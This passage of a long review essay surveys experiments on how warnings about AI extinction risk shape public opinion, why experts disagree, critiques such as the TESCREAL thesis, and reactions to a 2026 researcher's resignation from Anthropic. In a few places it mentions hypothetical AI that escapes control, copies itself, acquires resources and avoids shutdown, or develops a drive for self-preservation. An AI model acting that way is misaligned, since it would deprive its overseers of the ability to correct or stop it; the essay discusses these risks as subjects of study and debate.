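Swoboda and colleagues answer that ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear, without either causing the other. More money could also pay for work on both present and future dangers. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party, but its point about cause and effect is still good.

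Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks distracts people from its immediate harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions on one subject, which was existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

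In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The question asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Someone can believe that AI could kill everyone and still think it very unlikely to happen, so the answers don't measure perceived likelihood alone. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this problem and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

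The effects on present harms were inconsistent:

| Judgement about immediate risks | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall in perceived impact supports the distraction hypothesis. It narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and it didn't reappear in the third and largest experiment. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. Gilardi concluded that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

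This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers stop caring about biased algorithms, but it doesn't settle whether the critics are right about institutions. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so a story or bill about extinction could displace one about bias even if every reader and legislator cared about both. Researchers would have to study news coverage, budgets and legislation to find out whether this happens.

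### Fear and hope

The tone of a warning may affect what people want to do about the risk. In an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford, Roniger divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read different versions of an article explaining that AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control. One version was frightening, one was hopeful and described efforts to reduce the risk, and one began with fear and ended with hope. The fourth group read no article.

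The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers gave existential risk the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who gave it the lowest rating was about a third as large as in the control group. Fear was also the strongest influence on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among those who read the hopeful article, although the differences between the articles weren't statistically significant. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible than other readers found theirs, and were more likely to think regulation would work. The frightening and hopeful articles both slightly increased people's intention to look for more information and talk about the risks.

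Roniger wrote the articles and used only one for each tone, so they may have differed in more than emotion. The claim that fear explains the results is also less secure than the comparison between articles, because participants were randomly assigned an article but not a level of fear. People who frighten easily may have rated the risk highly anyway. Roniger acknowledges that much of the work was exploratory.

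### Arguments that change people's estimates

Katja Grace and Nathan Young, who had compiled the catalogue of arguments about AI risk for AI Impacts, wanted to know which ones would persuade ordinary Americans. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again.

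In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If everyone who changed their estimate had picked the direction by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the arguments may have had very little effect.

One of the eleven "arguments" was a decoy that claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates. Evidently, people who call an argument compelling don't always mean that it supports its conclusion.

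The most effective arguments were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people using AI to impose their own values or to develop dangerous technologies. The argument that AI would resemble a second species was less effective. This is the closest the polls come to testing an analogy, but the arguments differed in too many other ways to attribute the result to the analogy. The groups were also small, since dividing 500 people among eleven arguments would have left only about 45 readers for each.

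The appeal to expert opinion did worst. A reader of the post plausibly suggested that this was because the argument quoted experts who put the risk at around 5%. Participants had started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so many of them would have had a reason to lower their estimates. Counterarguments also mattered. In the first poll, which listed some under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them.

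A live event produced a larger change. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares polled people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

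Nate Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the book and leads MIRI, an institute that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. His involvement doesn't invalidate the figures, but the poll had no control group, and some people may have given higher numbers because they had just heard an hour-long argument for them. The audience was also unusual, since even before the talk their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

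### The message test

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know what would make people act. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

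Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues take the dangers of advanced AI seriously and openly want to mobilise the public for stricter regulation. They conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. This conclusion is more credible because it doesn't obviously favour their own concerns, but their test supports only part of it.

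This method forces people to choose, so it measures relative appeal. A person who found all 18 messages alarming would still have to mark one in every four as the least compelling, so a low score doesn't mean a message has no effect or puts people off. Nobody in the test had to sign or send anything. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely linked political action to the threat to their own work, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most appealing theme may therefore not be the best at getting people to act.

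Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. The mental health average was low largely because of one message about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst almost equally often. Different messages about extinction might also have scored higher.

The paper suggests that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers outside their own experience, but the test didn't measure any of these. Roniger's results count against a simple version of the claim about death, since people who read the frightening article became slightly more interested in the subject. The claim about experience has better support. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Every story about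 AI risks increased readers' concern, but stories with individual victims increased it more than stories with statistics, apparently because they were more vivid.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Extinction stories raised fear in some of these experiments and ranked last in another. The results are easier to reconcile when we consider the comparisons and questions used in each experiment.

| Experiment | Compared with | Outcome | Result for warnings of catastrophe |
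|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | No headlines | AI's perceived capability for catastrophe | Higher |
| Roniger | No article | Perceived risk and support for regulation | Higher |
| Hou and colleagues | The same people before reading | Views of AI's effect on society | More negative |
| AI Impacts | The same people before reading | Estimated probability | Slightly higher, if at all |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Messages about other dangers | Which message is most compelling | Last |

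A warning about existential risk from AI can be more effective than no warning but less effective than a warning about jobs.

Perceived risk and willingness to act can also move in opposite directions. As a rough model, suppose a person's motive to act is *p* × *e*, where *p* is the chance of disaster as they see it and *e* is how far they believe action would reduce it. Someone with *p* = 0.05 and *e* = 0.4 has a motive of 0.02. If a frightening article doubles *p* to 0.10 but lowers *e* to 0.1 by persuading them that hardly anything would help, their motive falls to 0.01. A hopeful article that leaves *p* unchanged and raises *e* to 0.6 would increase their motive from 0.02 to 0.03. This would explain how Roniger's hopeful article could win at least as much support for regulation as the frightening one while raising perceived risk less.

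These experiments also measured opinions within minutes of reading. In ordinary life, people encounter the same comparison repeatedly, which could strengthen a small effect. They often encounter a competing comparison as well, which could cancel it.

### An experiment on the comparison itself

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies only whether AI is compared to a god, a corporation, a dictator, a weapon or a tool, and measures the perceived risk of extinction. Cheng and colleagues recorded the metaphors people volunteered but didn't assign any. The experiments on headlines and articles changed the facts along with the framing, and Hou and colleagues varied humanlike language in general rather than specific analogies.

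The missing experiment could use a passage of about 300 words that explains the case for AI risk and the main objections to it. Six groups would read versions that differ only in the comparison made in the first sentence and in two short reminders of it later.

| Comparison | What it might change |
|---|---|
| A god | AI's perceived power, but perhaps also trust in it |
| A corporation | Support for regulation |
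| A dictator | Fear that AI will take control |
| A weapon | Fear of the people who use AI |
| A tool | Less fear of AI acting by itself |
| None | Nothing, since this group is the baseline |

The comparison has to come early in the passage because it had no effect when placed at the end of the crime story. Each comparison should also appear in several differently worded passages. Otherwise a result attributed to the "god" comparison might come from how one writer worded it.

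Participants would first type their estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI and, separately, of permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts found that people gave much lower numbers when they chose from buttons, so everyone should answer in the same format. Participants would then rate their worry and their support for particular policies. Finally, they would be given a real chance to send a message to their representative, because it is easier to say you would write to a politician than to do it.

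To detect a difference of size *d* between two groups, researchers need roughly

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

people in each. Here *z*₁ depends on how strictly they guard against false alarms, and *z*₂ on how sure they want to be of detecting a real effect. With the usual 5% threshold, an 80% chance of detection and a small effect of 0.2, this gives 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.04, or about 393. But comparing five metaphors with the baseline means five chances of a false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 1% for each comparison raises *z*₁ to 2.58 and *n* to about 584, for a total of 3,504 people. Steen and colleagues excluded about 15% of participants from their largest experiment, so it would be wise to recruit about 4,150.

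That many participants would be enough to detect effects on worry and policy support, but possibly not on probability estimates. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a change of five points. In the AI Impacts poll, whole arguments moved the average estimate by only 1.3 points. Detecting a change that small between two groups would take nearly 6,000 people in each, even for a single comparison.

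Asking participants for an estimate before the reading would reduce the number needed, because researchers could then allow for how worried each person already was. If the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8, about 36% of the original sample would be enough. But people who have just typed "10%" may type it again. To make this less likely, researchers could ask for the first estimate a week before the reading, among questions about other risks. They could also repeat the survey two weeks after the reading to see whether any effect had lasted.

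## How the comparisons work among experts and in public dispute

The participants in most framing experiments had probably given AI risk little thought, whereas specialists have usually heard the main arguments many times and still disagree. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, puts it below 1%.

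### Why experts disagree

One possible explanation is that the sceptics don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers. The participants said how well they knew certain technical terms, rated nine statements about AI, read a short passage and rated the statements again.

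Their answers clustered into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we can always switch off a system that behaves badly. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

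Many participants didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the vocabulary were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

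Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Similarly, people who can define "transubstantiation" are more likely than average to be Catholic, but probably not because learning the word converted them. About 90% of the people Field emailed never replied, and the sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the study. These researchers knew the terms and were worried, so they alone could account for part of the link between familiarity and worry. The link was also weak, as familiarity with instrumental convergence explained only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated.

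Field didn't ask which comparisons people had in mind, though "tool" and "agent" sound like analogies and Field describes the "agent" group as comparing AI to a species more than to software. Someone could agree that future AI will have no goals of its own because of how language models work, without comparing it to a tool. The reading passages, which included a vivid story about the near future and a news article that didn't mention extinction, all had small and similar effects. Only 87 people reached the passages, about 22 for each, so the survey could have missed any effect that wasn't large.

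In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to debate it at length. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other subjects, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected a top crux like this to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. That figure is an average over the possible answers, so a surprising answer could narrow the gap more.

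The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the sceptics' view that AI could well cause a catastrophe within 1,000 years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery in that time, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon things could go wrong.

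This study comes closer than Field's to showing that analogies influence people's views. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Those are different reference classes, and the second also compares AI to a more intelligent species. But the starting points were not randomly assigned, so participants may have picked the precedent that suited an opinion they already held.

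*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to break down the arguments that experts made as guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk, including 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what would cause what, but rarely about present facts or whether extinction would be bad.

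Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. LeCun expected people to have AI assistants that block manipulative messages much as a spam filter does. Neither analogy proves much. No known law rules out safe software the way physics rules out perpetual motion, so Yampolskiy also needs his other premises, such as that no complex program has ever stayed free of bugs. Spam filters let some spam through, which is tolerable because one bad email rarely ruins anyone. The two men disagree about whether people could recover from a failure, and each analogy assumes an answer to that question.

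Koçak and colleagues analyse what people say, which may differ from how they reached their opinions. Experts use analogies to explain their views on AI risk, but none of these studies shows that analogies produce their estimates. More discussion doesn't reliably bring agreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgements from 272 experts. Their typical estimate of harm was "substantial", but they still differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe was.

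### Inside the AI safety community

Experts also learn about AI risk from one another. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe a community that grew out of effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and *longtermism* (the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority). They examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research, and prize competitions, and argue that these reinforce one another. For example, a student might read a forecast on a forum, choose a career because of it, and publish research that a later forecaster cites.

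Most academic fields recruit and fund people in similar ways. But a cancer researcher can eventually test a drug on patients, while nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. Without such a test, a community's shared assumptions can go uncorrected for longer.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, ran an essay contest on AI risk and gave its two top prizes to essays that challenged common arguments in the AI safety community. One argued from interest rates that investors didn't expect AI to transform the economy soon. The other, by Quintin Pope, criticized an analogy with evolution. Some people expect AI's abilities to jump suddenly, as human abilities did after a long period of slow biological change. Pope replied that humans made the jump when they began to pass on knowledge through culture, and that AI training has no comparable step ahead.

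Safety researchers and other engineers also differ culturally. Field draws on the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which uses thought experiments about very advanced ones. Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers in 2022 and found that they preferred technical material by people in their own field. A story about a genie or a paperclip maximiser may therefore put off the specialists best able to judge whether the comparison fits.

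### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the community's history explains much of what it believes. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they group together seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were a 1990s branch of transhumanism with libertarian leanings, cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space, and "rationalism" here means the community around LessWrong. Gebru and Torres make several claims about them:

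1. The movements share members, funders and ideas.
2. They inherited attitudes from twentieth-century eugenics, which aimed to improve humanity by influencing who had children.
3. Their hopes of utopia drive the race to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that can do most kinds of mental work.
4. Engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can specify in advance what counts as working correctly.

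The evidence for overlapping membership is good. Nick Bostrom co-founded a transhumanist association, and Yudkowsky took part in the extropians' discussions before he began writing about rationality. Transhumanism is also linked to eugenics through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the term and was president of the British Eugenics Society. But this link doesn't show that people who now fear misaligned AI share Huxley's views on heredity.

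In 2023, James Hughes, who has also written about millennialism, and Eli Sennesh objected that an earlier version of the thesis treats loosely connected groups as a conspiracy and overlooks left-wing transhumanists. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024 that the acronym lumps together people with very different beliefs, including some who want to build AGI as fast as possible and others who want governments to ban it. Gebru and Torres can answer that both sides believe AGI will decide humanity's future. The blog post *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* likewise calls the dispute "essentially a sectarian disagreement" between people who expect machines with godlike powers.

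A shared belief in the power of AI might still come from evidence about AI. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades working on neural networks, not on transhumanism, and came to fear extinction after seeing what the networks could do. Companies also have ordinary reasons to build AGI, since software that could do most jobs would be extremely valuable. The claim about testing is the most useful part of the thesis, partly because it would be just as strong if none of the seven movements had existed. Many people who fear misaligned AI would agree with it.

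### What the labels do

Disputes about AI often rely on short labels that shift attention from a claim to the kind of person making it. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the AI risk movement had the hallmarks of a "millenarian apocalypse cult". The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* mocks "new Jeremiahs" who use existential risk to reinvent themselves as public intellectuals.

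| Label | What it suggests about the speaker | What evidence would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Cult member | Can't safely disagree with the group | The group punishes critics or people who leave |
| Doomer | Is gloomy by temperament | The speaker predicts disaster on most subjects |
| Prophet | Claims knowledge that nobody can check | The speaker won't say what would count against the claim |
| Shill | Profits if people believe the claim | The speaker has shares, a salary or a grant at stake |

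"Jeremiah" is an odd insult for someone with a record of false alarms, since in the Bible Jerusalem falls much as Jeremiah warned. The same column mentions "climate Cassandras", though Cassandra in Greek myth was always right and never believed.

Critics also use religious language against AI enthusiasts. Katie Couric Media's *Doomsday Isn't Inevitable, Actually* (2026) uses the phrase "end-time fascists" and describes powerful men in the AI race as "hell-bent on accelerating the apocalypse". Some enthusiasts invite such descriptions. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) ends with a list of "patron saints". But the enthusiasts' vocabulary is no better evidence of whether AI will go well or badly than the vocabulary of people who warn about it.

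Questions about a speaker, like questions about the origin of a belief, are fair when the speaker is asking for trust, but they matter much less when others can check the argument. The same test should apply to both sides, so someone who distrusts a safety researcher because of a grant should also distrust an investor with shares in AI companies.

In a 2024 post about climate change on the Uehiro blog, Neil Levy considers a subtler version of this argument, that we should discount forecasts of catastrophe because humans find them attractive. That attraction could justify some caution about how readily such forecasts spread, but it doesn't show which of them are false.

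People also judge sincerity by behaviour. Wennerberg says that most people who believed in a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year would be frantic, and finds it strange that safety researchers discuss the risk in guarded, clinical prose. Members of the protest group Stop AI have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, and some lived in homeless shelters to campaign. Nobody doubts their sincerity, but Wennerberg thinks the cause may have driven them "a little bit mad". People who warn about AI can therefore seem insincere if they stay calm, or unbalanced if they take drastic action, whether or not they are right.

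### What Jacob Coxon wrote

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, quotes most of the seven-post thread. Coxon wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red on AI's potential* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces two more posts. In one, Coxon predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". In the other, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was "not a marketing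 stunt", and that executives sound more sensible in the press than in private.

Coxon also explained why the companies carry on. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first. This is what Hughes called exclusive messianism. Coxon suggested that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

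These posts use the language of racing and gambling, not religion. The best-known analogy came afterwards, when Coxon told CBS News that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator* (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill"*, 2026). The thread barely argues why AI would turn against people. It mostly reports how two companies behave and what their staff believe, so how persuasive it is depends a good deal on whether Coxon is a reliable witness.

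So it matters how long he worked at Anthropic. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to three years "at the lab", but those years were split between Anthropic and OpenAI. According to paddo, he joined Anthropic only in July, which means he stayed for about two months at most, though the same post also gives the figure as four. A short stay limits what he could have seen at Anthropic, but not at OpenAI.

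### How people responded

The most important replies came from people still working at the companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he also conceded that the company had no plan yet. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution". Dario Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, although his own essay on slowing down ruled out a halt to training.

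These replies are good first-hand evidence that some of the people building AI fear it could kill everyone. They don't show that the fear is correct, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate.

Paddo thinks the replies explain why the first post had 169 million views within five days, while Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI over safety had reached about 6 million. Fortune (2026) points instead to a change in public mood, though both explanations may be right. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view earlier in 2026, and by September 77% of Americans in one poll were worried about higher electricity bills.

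Some people took the warning at face value and were angry. The computer scientist Cal Newport treated Hubinger's estimate as a threat in the title of his response, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, complained of "another doomsday AI post" that left the public unsure what to do.

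Other responses were about the kind of person who gives such warnings. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial published three days after the resignation, compares Coxon to Greta Thunberg and Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass starvation in 1970. This is the argument from a record of failed prophecies, and as usual it is hard to decide which cases belong in the record. Ehrlich, for example, predicted famine, not extinction. A list of failed predictions might show that people exaggerate, but it isn't evidence of a cult. The editorial also opens by quoting Coxon as saying that AI "can kill us all by the end of the decade", when Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it *could*.

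Another group of critics thinks the fear serves the industry. Kat Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that AI companies have imposed the story of extinction by persuading the public that only they understand their creations. Ball is right that building a system doesn't make someone an expert on the end of humanity. But the companies didn't invent the story. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Ball mentions, is older than OpenAI and Anthropic.

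Coxon answered the charge of hype by telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested and had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's value. This makes a financial motive less likely in his case, though it doesn't rule out a wish for attention. The charge is harder to dismiss for the companies, which were both preparing to sell shares to the public. One test would be to compare what executives say in public with what they write privately. If the fear were mainly advertising, they should sound more frightened in public, but Coxon reported the opposite.

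The subtitle of Rebecca Solnit's essay *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026) contrasts "worshippers of machines" with human beings. Much of the essay is about harm that AI is already doing, such as the gas that data centres burn. A reader could accept all of that and Coxon's warning too. Whether executives worship machines makes no difference to the emissions or to the chance of losing control of AI.

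### Baptists, bootleggers and bishops

Andreessen compares support for limits on AI to support for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that those laws had two kinds of supporter. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers wanted to sell liquor when the legal shops were closed. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are executives who want regulation that keeps out competitors. He warns that the bootleggers usually get what they want.

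The comparison is useful for examining a particular law. If a licensing rule costs a small company as much as a giant one, there is good reason to ask who lobbied for it. But Yandle's theory explains how regulations win support and can't establish whether a danger is real. Alcohol harms people even though bootleggers profited from Sunday closing laws. Andreessen's firm also invests in AI companies, so by his own reasoning readers should ask what he would gain from a lack of regulation.

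Some supporters of limits don't fit either role neatly. In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, Robbins (2026) criticises the campaign group ControlAI, which wants Britain to ban superintelligence, for taking money from the billionaire Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, so a ban could cost him money.

Actual clergy have also joined the campaign. The Bishop of Hereford and members of both houses of Parliament signed ControlAI's letter to the prime minister. Paolo Benanti, the friar who criticised Thiel, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. They could agree on a ban even though they are unlikely to share a theology.

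Robbins compares the bishop and the politicians to the English elite of 1014, when an archbishop preached that the world was nearing its end while ordinary people worried about Vikings. AI had not previously featured in surveys that ask Britons to name the country's main problems without prompting. Such surveys are a useful check on polls that ask directly about extinction, which may record a concern people rarely think about. Robbins also argues that campaigners who really believed in the danger would have to support Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb illegal data centres. But someone can think a risk is serious and still expect air strikes to make things worse.

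The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) describes a debate among scholars and clergy that dealt more directly with the religious comparison. Beth Singler compared uploading minds to the Rapture, in which some Christians expect God to lift believers to heaven. She wanted to know why people so often imagine the future of AI as either salvation or annihilation. Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford who worked on AI policy in the House of Lords, said that politicians had failed to take warnings about AI seriously for a decade. Croft knows the Book of Revelation better than most critics of AI doom predictions, and he didn't think that the predictions' resemblance to it was a reason to ignore the risk.
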